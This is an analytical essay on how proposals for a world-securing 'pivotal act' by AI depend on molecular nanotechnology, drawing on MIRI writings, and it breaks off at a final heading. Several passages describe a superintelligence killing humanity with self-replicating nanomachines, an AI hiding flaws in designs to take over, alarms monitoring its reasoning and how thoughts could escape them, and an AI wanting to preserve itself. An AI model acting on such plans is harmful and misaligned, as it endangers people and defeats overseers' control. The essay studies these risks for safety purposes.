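# How far proposals for a single world-securing AI task depend on molecular nanotechnology

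## Background: one decisive task, and the technology proposed for it

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually with the help of a powerful AI. It is typically meant to stop anyone else from building an AI that causes a global catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the idea in the 2010s. They hoped that the first very capable AI would need to be safe enough for only one large engineering job of this kind, and that humanity could put off the harder problem of building an AI fit to act on its own in the long run. The technology they named most often was molecular manufacturing, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler first outlined in 1981. It would build products by mechanically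 guiding molecules into chosen positions, using machines that can also build more machines.

### Why size alignment to one task

MIRI's researchers expected every added capability to make an AI harder to align. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, concluded that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He argued that developers should pick the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer risky-looking physical steps.

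An AI built for such a plan is a task-directed AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. (Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky set out much of this vocabulary.) The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think a task-directed AGI is easier to make safe. It can question its operators before and during the job, and its builders can limit its abilities to what the job requires. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is difficult, but probably less difficult than telling it everything that people value. Yudkowsky claimed only that this approach changes the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also leaves whoever gives the orders with a temptation to misuse the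 AI for as long as it runs.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the discussion under that page that the restriction has a large drawback and adds little safety. Operators would have to take part in every medium-term decision, whereas an AI that predicted their instructions could keep working without waiting for them, and Christiano expected its wrong predictions to be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky answered that a sovereign is probably much harder to build, because an AI can learn to avoid side effects without learning all of human value. If Christiano is right, a plan built around one bounded task would be much slower and only slightly safer.

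MIRI (2017) gives the fullest outline of how such a task fits into a larger strategy, in the "Strategic background" section of that year's fundraising appeal. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, asked what the most likely way to reach it was, and repeated the question until it arrived at something people could do now. This gave eight steps.

MIRI reasoned backward from its final goal, good long-run outcomes for all sentient beings. It argued that nobody can yet describe these outcomes with much confidence, and that a group that hurried to lock in its own idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore first needs a stable period in which to gather knowledge and judgment, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI. That period cannot begin while some group might still cause a global catastrophe by building a misaligned AI, so the third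 step back is to end this "acute risk period". The fourth is a "risk-mitigating technology" with which to end it. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have task-directed AGI develop it, and expected a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks to suffice.

The sixth step is a minimal aligned AGI, an aligned AI with only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected readers who took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned". He wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also limit its capabilities, and that a good plan should work or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. The seventh step requires the project that builds the AI to have tight security, trustworthy command and enough lead time (the interval before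 its rivals have a comparable AI) to spend much of it on safety. It also requires the developers to understand which parts of the system are solving which problems. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions. Its own research addressed the eighth step, steering the field early toward kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. Bensinger added that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, and that MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI.

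The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which has the least detail. MIRI wrote that several plausible future technologies could end the acute risk period but named none. When a reader asked for more of the strategy, Bensinger replied that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had gone back and forth about how to discuss them. The reader then asked which technologies MIRI had in mind, guessing human intelligence enhancement and whole-brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain so that it thinks as that person would).

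### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky had been more specific in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, where the term covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and in later usage events that secure a win for humanity or drastically raise the chances of one. He kept the definition narrow because people whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they hoped are tempted to keep arguing, by some strained route, that it is "relevant". For instance, an AI that could only output machine-checked proofs of chosen theorems would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but the proofs would be one of a great many inputs and the world would be in as much danger as before. Yudkowsky lists proving the Riemann hypothesis among the events that do not qualify.

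The same page illustrates the threshold with a card game. Someone deals from a deck containing a few aces until an ace turns up. The aces stand for superintelligent AIs, with red for good and black for catastrophic. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

Nanotechnology is on the list of events that could qualify as pivotal, but only if it gives the AI's operators a direct route to another item on the list, such as greatly enhancing human intelligence or preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. In Yudkowsky's example, the operators have an AI that can build molecular machines but models human minds only crudely. They order it to build a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed, then use the device to emulate fifty researchers at 10,000 times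 normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but the act is pivotal because they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

The term *pivotal act* spread widely only after 2020. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complained that people had stretched the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years. One commenter on the post objected to the concept itself, arguing that engineers make nuclear power plants safe with many layers of defence and hardly ever with one heroic intervention. In the commenter's view, asking for a pivotal act pushes people toward tidy stories, such as nanobots that destroy the world's GPUs (the chips that train AI), and away from the many smaller changes that provide most of the safety. Bensinger replied that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without someone acting deliberately, and that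 AGI is too new for general rules about complex systems to settle the matter. Past experience favours the commenter, but it includes no case of the kind Bensinger was worried about. Even if Bensinger is right, someone still has to find an act that works, and whether the one MIRI's researchers mentioned most would work depends largely on chemistry and time.

### Molecular manufacturing

Chemists normally mix substances in solution and let heat knock the molecules together until some meet in the right orientation. Drexler proposed guiding the reactions with mechanical devices instead, which *Nanosystems* (Drexler 1992) calls mechanosynthesis. The method is attractive because a machine can choose one bond among many identical ones by its position alone. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes the cycle in *What is a Nanofactory?*.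 A tool carrying one or more atoms moves up to the surface of the workpiece, where the atoms bond to that spot or the tool pulls atoms away from it. The tool then withdraws, and the machine recharges it for the next site. Most proposals have this happen in a very high vacuum, where there are few stray molecules for a reactive tool to bond with by mistake.

Drexler came to this idea through proteins. In *Molecular engineering*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) pointed out that living cells already contain molecular-scale motors, pumps and programmed production lines. Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that engineers did not need to, because they could choose sequences that fold reliably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has some 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700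 folded predictably, engineers would have 10^600 to choose from. Designed proteins could then serve as the first molecular machines. Because proteins need water and moderate temperatures, Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from densely bonded structures that could work without water and at very high or low temperatures. Drexler wrote that anyone who denied this could work would have to hold that protein design will never be feasible, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. Protein design is now an established practice with its own software, and the serious doubt that remains is about whether protein machines could build the second generation.

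*Engines of Creation*, Drexler's popular book of 1986, introduced the "assembler", a device smaller than a cell with a stubby arm that bonds atoms or small groups of atoms to a workpiece as a coded tape directs. The book also explained how anything so small could matter on a human scale. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation. Drexler allowed a generous one billion atoms for an assembler together with everything it needs to copy itself. Placing a million atoms per second, it finishes a copy in

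10^9 atoms ÷ 10^6 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or about seventeen minutes. Working alone it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy makes copies too, so the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2^36, more than 68 billion. If the atoms are mostly carbon, a single replicator weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and the total passes one tonne after some 65 doublings, or eighteen hours. The sum assumes that raw material, energy and cooling never run short.

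In *Nanosystems* Drexler narrowed the idea and tried to give it a firmer basis, with chapters on thermal vibration, errors, friction and energy loss. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records Drexler's view that the earlier book explored the limits of what might be possible, while *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively for a smaller range of materials and uses. Drexler also denied ever having proposed a "universal assembler" that could make any object, a notion some critics had attacked. The emphasis also moved from free-floating replicators to the nanofactory, a machine perhaps the size of a desktop printer that makes atomically precise products, including copies of itself.

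The preferred building material for a nanofactory is diamondoid, which here means any stiff solid with a dense network of covalent bonds, such as diamond, silicon carbide or carbon nanotubes. Chemists also use the word for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Stiffness matters because heat makes everything vibrate at this scale, and a flexible arm would move far enough to put atoms in the wrong place. The factory would take in simple molecules such as propane or acetylene, along with electricity and cooling. Its smallest machines would make tiny blocks, and successively larger machines would join them into bigger ones. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's 1992 design has ten stages and would make a product of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour. If such a factory weighs a kilogram and can make all its own parts, it can copy itself in about an hour.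 One factory would become about a thousand in ten hours and nearly 17 million in a day, if supplies keep up.

A pivotal act depends more on this copying than on the precision. One working factory would let a small group make very large quantities of whatever the act required, while a laboratory that spent years making one perfect molecular machine would have changed nothing in the outside world.

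Most of what people now call nanotechnology has no such power. The US government's definition covers any work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, separates nanomaterials and DNA origami (shapes folded from strands of DNA) from Drexler's proposal, because neither allows programmable manufacture of large objects. GiveWell also found no scientific consensus on whether Drexler's version is possible even in principle. Several prominent scientists, including the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, have rejected it.

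The biological machines that Drexler took as a starting point already exist, and some of them copy themselves. They work in water and are made of soft, flexible parts. Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues (2026) review tools for designing them in *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, and note that decades of interest in Drexler's "hard nanotechnology" have produced little success in building working machines. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft and hard nanotechnology lie on a continuous gradient. At the soft end, molecules are difficult to design but fairly easy to make with existing techniques, while at the hard end, design is simple but nobody can yet make the parts. An AI that is good at design would therefore help soon with proteins, and could design a diamondoid factory long before anyone was able to build it.

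### What the plan assumes

A single-task plan that relies on molecular manufacturing makes five assumptions. First, the task must require this technology, or the choice is arbitrary. Second, designing the technology must be comparatively safe to ask of an AI whose alignment is still imperfect, since that was the reason for confining the AI to one task. Third, the machines must be physically possible. Fourth, once a group has a sufficiently capable AI, it must get the technology working before its rivals catch up, which depends on how much laboratory work even a very capable AI could skip. Fifth, no easier task can do the same job. If this last assumption is false, a single task in biology or software could still end the acute risk period without a nanofactory.

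## How much the proposals depend on nanotechnology

MIRI's researchers brought up nanotechnology for three purposes, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. In some passages they used it to illustrate how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. In others they used it as a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do if it set out to destroy humanity. In a few, it is what they wanted an AI to build.

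### "Melt all GPUs"

The best-known example of a pivotal act comes from a written conversation in September 2021, in which Yudkowsky argued about how hard alignment is with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic fellow alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, AGI would be limited to a few groups for three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if they ran it on enough hardware. Before then, someone would have to use an AGI to change the situation. His example was to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all the world's GPUs.

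He rejected the example as a plan in the same message. He wrote that machines operating in the open would meet so many complications that aligning the AI controlling them would take an enormous amount of work, so "we should do some other thing instead". He had another act in mind, which he did not name. He wrote that it was easier to align but also outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously discuss. As an example, melting GPUs had roughly the right power and degree of political unacceptability, and it allowed him to tell anyone who was outraged that he did not plan to do it.

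Yudkowsky used the example again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list, hosted by MIRI, of reasons to expect catastrophe. In point 6, he called burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop other groups from destroying the world within six months to three years. He added that if it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the minimal pivotal task and he could no longer deny wanting it.

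In a later exchange, a critic proposed an act that needs no AI: destroying every chip factory on Earth with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let the surviving GPUs run an AGI. Nanomachines that melted the GPU farms and kept anyone from networking new GPUs would be pivotal, because AGI development would stay suspended until someone chose to allow it again. The example therefore needs something that can find its targets anywhere and keep working for decades despite people's efforts to get around it.

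Other readers doubted that even nanomachines would manage this. One pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers could study how the machines recognise a forbidden chip and design one that the machines would miss. A defender of the example replied that a group with such machines could also take further action. Another reader expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as the act began. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not see how any group would realistically get into a position to act. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The doubts about processors and chip design apply only to an example that Yudkowsky had already disowned, but the political problem would apply to any act outside the Overton window, including the one he kept to himself.

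### The claim that no weak act exists

The comparison with nanomachines would be misleading if a much less powerful act were enough. Yudkowsky rejected that possibility in point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, where he claimed that there are no "pivotal weak uses" of AI. Such a use would have to meet three conditions: the AI would be too weak to do great harm even if misaligned, the act would still stop every other group from destroying the world a year later, and people could not already do it without AI.

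Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had found a task that an AI weak enough to be safe could do and that would stop other groups from building dangerous AI, and that there was no reason to think one existed. The other groups do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. Anyone who cannot work out how to stop them must rely on an AI that thinks of things people could not, and such an AI is no longer weak enough to be safe. Having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but it would not delay a rival laboratory.

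Training is another difficulty, according to point 11. Developers cannot teach an AI to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, because each failure is too expensive. They also cannot make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to learn in a cheap, safe setting and then do something very different in the world, and both its skill and its alignment would have to carry over.

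The evidence for point 7 is mostly that people have looked for a weak act and not found one. In the exchange about chip factories, one participant argued that if an act within human reach could work, someone would already be carrying it out. The critic called this "an incredibly bad argument", since the same reasoning would rule out every invention. The participant replied that inventors have no deadline and can build on one another's work, whereas a pivotal act has to rely on what people know now and work before anyone builds AGI. That is a fair answer, but it makes the obstacle partly a shortage of time, so an AI might help by doing ordinary research faster, without having ideas that no human could have.

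In 2023, Bensinger thought that people could build nanotechnology without AGI and should try, but that a misaligned AGI would probably destroy them before they finished. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI would need to be noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering, and that this was why he was not gathering the smartest people alive to do the world-securing task themselves. If Bensinger is right, many AIs of roughly human ability, running fast, might be enough. Such systems are much closer to the "weak" ones that Yudkowsky had dismissed.

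Ngo suggested two acts that did not involve nanotechnology. An AI might help monitor all potential AGI projects well enough that the United States and China could run a joint project without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it might produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries do not behave as the monitoring plan requires, and that any monitoring they would accept would stop working once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI did so little in this plan that people could try it without one, though he asked them not to because he expected it to backfire. He thought the second plan needed arguments so persuasive that they would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

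Ngo had expected these answers and did not press the point, since he thought he had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics, so neither proposal was discussed much. Yudkowsky's case against monitoring rests on a prediction about governments, and he has since given governments a larger role in his own proposals. In 2023 he publicly called for them to track GPUs and stop large training runs, which would achieve politically what the nanomachines were supposed to achieve by force. He did not think this was likely to happen, but the obstacles are unrelated to nanotechnology.

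In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch questioned whether a sufficient strategy has to be politically unacceptable. According to one reader's paraphrase of the dispute, Critch believed that acceptable steps alone could bring about a pivotal outcome, and Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", included unacceptable steps. The reader suspected that nobody involved could yet name a sufficient strategy without them. Point 7 is therefore a reasonable summary of a search that has failed so far, though it doesn't prove that the search must fail.

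### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's most vivid account of nanotechnology describes an attack on humanity. In point 2 of *AGI Ruin*, he argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with a moderately good channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. He used nanotechnology as his example because others had already analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve. In his scenario, the AI orders molecules of its own design from commercial suppliers and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them. The molecules form a crude nanofactory, which builds better machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might find something better.

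In point 3 he listed several abilities that would make an AI lethal, and some of them involve no nanotechnology. The AI might break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or it might understand people well enough to treat them as machinery. The threat therefore consists of alternatives, any one of which might be enough. If the routes succeed or fail independently, with chances p1, p2 and so on, then

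P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

With five routes at 30% each, the result is 83%. Without nanotechnology there are four, and the result is still 76%. A plan that uses nanotechnology to save the world has a different structure, because every step has to succeed:

P(plan works) = P(the AI is aligned enough) × P(the machines are possible) × P(they are ready in time).

Each factor here is conditional on the earlier ones having gone well, and if any factor is zero, the product is zero. The percentages are invented, and real routes would not be independent, since an AI too weak for one would probably be too weak for several. But someone who doubts that Drexler's machines are possible has much more reason to give up the rescue plan than to stop worrying about the threat.

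*For FAI*, an online post whose title abbreviates "friendly AI", made a similar objection. It called molecular nanotechnology a burdensome detail, one that makes a story feel more plausible even though AI and nanotechnology together must be less probable than AI alone. Its author thought programmable replicators less likely than superhuman AI, and feared that invoking them without addressing their difficulties would damage AI researchers' credibility. This is a good objection to a plan that requires both technologies, but it has less force against a lower bound, where nanotechnology is one of several ways to lose.

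It still has some force there, because hacking and manipulation do not replace everything nanotechnology contributes to the scenario. An AI that controlled every computer and persuaded every politician would still need power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. As one critic of MIRI's argument pointed out, an AI has reason to wipe out humanity only if it is confident it can take over all the human work that keeps it running. Self-replicating machines powered by sunlight would give it that confidence almost at once. Without them, the AI would probably need robots and factories first, which take longer to build and are harder to hide. The physics Yudkowsky cited would then no longer imply that everyone dies in the same second.

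### Nanotechnology as the thing to build

Several other remarks by Yudkowsky suggest that nanotechnology was more than an illustration. A few minutes after he disowned the GPU example, he told Ngo that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it would do so by using a superintelligence only for "engineering nanosystems", which he thought lethally dangerous but less so than AI research. Later in the dialogue, he described protein factories that build nanofactories, which then build nanomachines.

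In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online chat from the same month, an anonymous participant asked why a few coordinated projects could not prevent the catastrophe by building an aligned AGI. Yudkowsky answered that they could not build "an AGI that builds a nanosystem", because aligning it would take longer than the two years they had. The participant had not mentioned nanotechnology, and building a nanosystem was Yudkowsky's own way of referring to the job.

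Yudkowsky was more explicit in a discussion under a post by Drexler, where he wrote of "building nanotech good enough to flip the tables". He said that the most alignable pivotal task would use such nanotechnology for something simpler and less fraught than disassembling all GPUs, but he again chose not to name the task. A surprised reader, who had always taken nanotechnology as a generic example of what an AGI might invent, asked how anyone knew that the technology needed for a real pivotal act could be designed without thinking about minds. Yudkowsky replied that "we basically know it's possible", and pointed to living cells, physics and existing design work. At least in this discussion, nanotechnology was part of the intended plan rather than a generic example.

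Bensinger wrote in 2023 that the kinds of pivotal act he was thinking about often involved "Drexler-style feats", so he left room for acts of other kinds. The phrase also covers more than diamondoid factories, since an unpublished 2017 estimate he mentioned in the same discussion was for par-biology nanotechnology. This means designed molecular machines about as capable as living cells, made from proteins or similar materials in water.

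Nanotechnology has a smaller part in Arbital's list of candidate acts, as a route to the other entries. These are enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive, uploading people to run at speeds closer to an AI's, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. Borderline cases include a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120, and a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies.

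In Yudkowsky's example of the fifty emulated researchers, the AI has to work out how to build the scanning device without simulating whole human brains as test cases. Running at 10,000 times normal speed, the researchers would do 500,000 person-years of work in one calendar year. Yudkowsky thought this could by itself make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all possible value and one that achieves almost none, because these would be the only uploads in the world.

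The same page lists a complete scan of a human brain, detailed enough to show the tiny sacs of chemicals at each synapse, among the possible existential catastrophes. Such a scan might reveal the brain's algorithms and quickly lead to an unaligned AI based on them. Whoever emulated the fifty researchers would therefore have to keep the scans from everyone else.

Bensinger would have used the two technologies in the opposite order. He favoured heavy investment in whole-brain emulation because he believed that nanotechnology required more time rather than a qualitatively superhuman mind. He thought humanity could readily pause AI progress with a thousand copies of the best researchers running at a thousand times normal speed. So the same small circle proposed each technology as a way to get the other. The two can substitute for each other only if someone can reach one without the other.

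### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky also used a harmless-sounding task in which an AI must place two strawberries on a particular plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Copying them this closely is far beyond present technology, so success would show that the AI is very capable. If it made the strawberries rather than something else it preferred, that would show that its developers can direct it. If it then stopped, it would be either corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown, or very well aligned with a subtle human idea of what doing nothing means.

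One defender of MIRI's strategy used "strawberry alignment" to mean the amount of alignment that a pivotal act requires. He thought that making an AI safe enough for the strawberry task was vastly easier than making one that could act on humanity's considered wishes, and similar "in both difficulty and kind" to what was needed to stop humanity from killing itself with other AIs.

Another alignment researcher doubted that the comparison was fair, because even an aligned AI might fail the test, so passing may be harder than the alignment problem that humanity has to solve. To pass, an AI that cares about people would have to stand by while 1.8 of them die every second and other groups move closer to building a misaligned AI. The researcher also thought it very difficult to train a mind to a high level of skill and have it stop after one job. An AI trained to breed a single puppy would probably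 plan to breed a second, and would want to preserve itself so that it could do so.

The objection holds against the instruction to do nothing else, but a pivotal act may not need such a strict instruction. An AI that melted GPUs or scanned brains would have to avoid serious side effects, but its operators could keep giving it orders, and it would not need a rule against helping a dying person. The strawberry task is therefore probably too strict a test of alignment in this respect, though it is also too lenient because an AI copying a strawberry has no human opponents.

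The task does not specify a technology. One critic assumed that the AI would have to invent nanotechnology to do it. Another thought it would instead take a very large number of moderately hard steps, many of them specific to strawberries and even to the genome of the chosen fruit. If so, advanced biology might be enough.

### Taking nanotechnology out

A simple test of how much each proposal depends on nanotechnology is to delete it and see what is left.

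Without molecular nanotechnology, most of the strategic argument still holds. MIRI's eight steps of 2017 don't name a technology, so they need no changes, although the fourth step still requires one. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists also holds, and the outlook is worse because one of the few strong candidates is no longer available. The warning about hostile AI loses its fastest scenario, but the others remain possible. The strawberry task can still be used to test alignment, provided that some other technology can copy cells.

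Yudkowsky's point about training still holds for any replacement task in which failures are expensive, dangerous or visible to opponents. But if the new task allowed millions of cheap and harmless attempts, developers could train the AI on the task itself, and the leap from a safe setting to a very different one would shrink or disappear. Yudkowsky accepted the general point, telling Ngo that he would change his research if machine-checkable proofs of theorems could save the world.

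Without nanotechnology, the proposal to melt all GPUs needs an equally powerful method that can reach every data centre, prevent new construction for as long as necessary and withstand attempts to evade it. Bombing would not prevent construction for that long. International enforcement could, but governments would then do most of the work instead of the AI. The proposal to upload fifty researchers needs two replacements, a way to scan brains finely enough and computers powerful enough to run the results thousands of times faster than biological brains. Human intelligence enhancement stays on Arbital's list unchanged because it never required nanotechnology, though it may be too slow for a lead time of two years.

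Yudkowsky's own proposal is the one that fails without nanotechnology, because the AGI was to think only about nanosystems and a single application of them. Another subject could replace nanotechnology only if it gave the operators as much power over the physical world and could still be studied without much thought about human minds or AI. A technology that meets one of these requirements may fail the other. Persuasion, for instance, might be powerful enough, but studying it means thinking about human minds. Nanotechnology was attractive because it seemed to meet both requirements.

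### The task that nobody published

The test cannot settle the most important case, because Yudkowsky did not publish the act he had in mind. He said that it is easier to align than melting all GPUs, that it is also outside the Overton window, and that it uses nanotechnology for a simpler purpose. He objected that the GPU-melting machines would have to operate all over the open world, so the machines he had in mind may work in a more confined space. Emulating researchers in a laboratory would fit, but so would other tasks, and nothing he wrote identifies it as the act he meant.

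Because Yudkowsky has not publicly disclosed the task he has in mind, outsiders cannot tell whether it needs self-replicating machines or only a few very good ones. They also cannot tell whether proteins in water would do, or whether it requires diamondoid machines, whose feasibility scientists dispute. Nor can they check that an AI for this task would be easier to align than one for his example, melting GPUs, or look for a less demanding way to achieve the same end. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had a plan for telling the people who would benefit from knowing the task, and whether it had the same political problems as the example. If it is as unacceptable as melting GPUs, a group with a well-aligned AI and a working nanofactory could still find that no government would let it proceed.

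## Why designing nanosystems was thought safer than other tasks

Yudkowsky preferred nanotechnology partly because designing molecular machines means working with atoms, forces and reaction rates, and much of that work requires no knowledge of people. An imperfectly aligned AI that works only on such a subject has fewer occasions to notice that its operators could stop it, and knows less that it could use against them. Yudkowsky thought other subjects were worse, but he did not think choosing this one made the AI safe.

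### The ranking of subjects

In his 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail", and that both were more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. He added that anyone able to align an AI well enough for that job could more sensibly start with another pivotal act that required less alignment.

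Ngo asked what made those subjects so dangerous, and whether it was that people could not check the work. Solving intellectual problems seemed safer to him than pursuing outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call it. He thought an intellectual problem is dangerous when a powerful mind can solve it only by thinking about subjects that make harmful strategies easy to find. He expected the first workable alignment method, if anyone found one, to be 98% keeping the AI away from risky subjects it did not need, and 2% getting it to think about one dangerous subject without devising a plan that kills everyone.

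By that standard, AI code and psychology are bad subjects because they are close to dangerous abilities. An AI expert at writing AIs could build a successor with goals its operators did not choose, and one that models people in detail could manipulate them. Mathematics is much safer. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, would somehow save the world, a system might produce it from a vast stock of fairly shallow proof patterns without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be harmless at the level of a "village idiot", and worried more about one at Einstein's level. But he knew of no theorem that would end the acute risk period, so he settled on nanosystem design, which was more dangerous but also more powerful.

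Designing nanosystems was ranked as safer than other tasks because of what the AI would have to think about while doing it. The products themselves would be unusually dangerous, since Yudkowsky used the same self-replicating machines to explain how an AI could kill everyone. People would also struggle to check a design with a billion atoms for a hidden flaw. An AI that wanted to take over would therefore gain more from this task than from most others if it knew that people existed, so the plan depends on the AI never working that out.

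### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

In 2022 Yudkowsky sketched such an AI in the comments on a post by Drexler about using superintelligent systems without letting them collude. It would be a single AGI that its builders had tried to make corrigible. It would think about nanotechnology and one application of it, but never about AI design, its programmers or any other mind. The builders would start it with no stored knowledge of the excluded subjects. They would also use their partial ability to read its reasoning to set off an alarm if it began to work out those subjects for itself.

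An alarm would end that whole course of research. Yudkowsky warned against stopping only the offending train of thought and letting the AI carry on, because "you just die as soon as the 20th such train of thought escapes detection". Suppose the alarm catches each dangerous train of thought with probability q, independently of the others, and that a single miss is fatal. Operators who carry on after every alarm survive n such thoughts with probability

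P(survival) = q^n.

With q = 0.95 and n = 20, the chance that the alarm catches every such thought is about 36%. If the operators stop for good at the first alarm, it only needs to catch the first such thought, and the chance of that is 95%. These numbers are invented, and real trains of thought would not be independent. An AI that keeps triggering the alarm may keep looking for a way around it, which would make later thoughts harder to catch.

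Under this rule, a false alarm would end the project, and the group might not have time to repeat it, since Yudkowsky assumed a lead of at most two years. The people judging whether an alarm was false would also have the most to lose by stopping. Yudkowsky called even this design "doomed". He claimed only that it was much safer than having several AIs watch one another for deception, which would require the AIs to think about minds and adversaries from the start.

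The usual way of building AI makes it hard to leave out knowledge of people. Large language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), pointed out that they learn how agents behave in the process. A group that started from such a model would have to remove the knowledge Yudkowsky wanted to exclude or train a new system on little besides physics and chemistry, and the new system might not be capable enough.

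### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky himself gave a strong reason to doubt that an AI can be brilliant at one subject and helpless at another. He told Ngo that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars but isn't close to being able to drive blue ones. Developers can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still have the basic ability, because whatever training finds for driving red cars will also work for blue ones. He noted that people have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars. He had earlier made a similar argument against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AIs to need separate training for each subject, and he thought GPT-3 generalised even more than he had claimed.

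If designing molecular machines draws on the same abilities as understanding people, an AI that can do the first will soon be able to learn the second. Yudkowsky's sketch allows for this by including an alarm, which would be unnecessary if the AI could not reason about minds. In that case, the AI's lack of knowledge about people would only delay the danger, and most of the safety would have to come from the alarm.

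How much time this gains depends on how much the two subjects, molecules and people, have in common. They differ far more than red and blue cars do for a driver. Ngo thought the gap might be wide enough to be useful. Evolution hardly selected human brains for science, so he expected an AI with Einstein's ability at science to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people will overestimate the gap as long as they don't know what the two abilities share. He added that he had not had much luck explaining this, so an outsider has little basis for judging how large the overestimate is.

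A participant in another online discussion expected any AI that could design working nanotechnology to be far better than people at hacking, and to understand attacks such as Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells. Rowhammer is a good example because it exploits electrical interference between tiny components, which an expert on nanoscale devices could understand without knowing any psychology. The person they were arguing with still hoped that developers could build an AI that was superhuman at nanotechnology and no better than people at other dangerous tasks.

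Protein design offers some support for that hope. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, Drexler credits AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and newer programs that design proteins with clearing an obstacle that had held up the path he proposed in 1981 for forty years. These programs work very well on molecules without any knowledge of people. But each solves only one well-defined part of the problem. Drexler expects several more generations of materials and devices between protein engineering and factories that build with atomic precision. Someone has to decide what to try next and interpret failed experiments, which a program that only designs proteins cannot do. Leaving more of this work to people makes the AI safer but slows the project.

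### People in the laboratory

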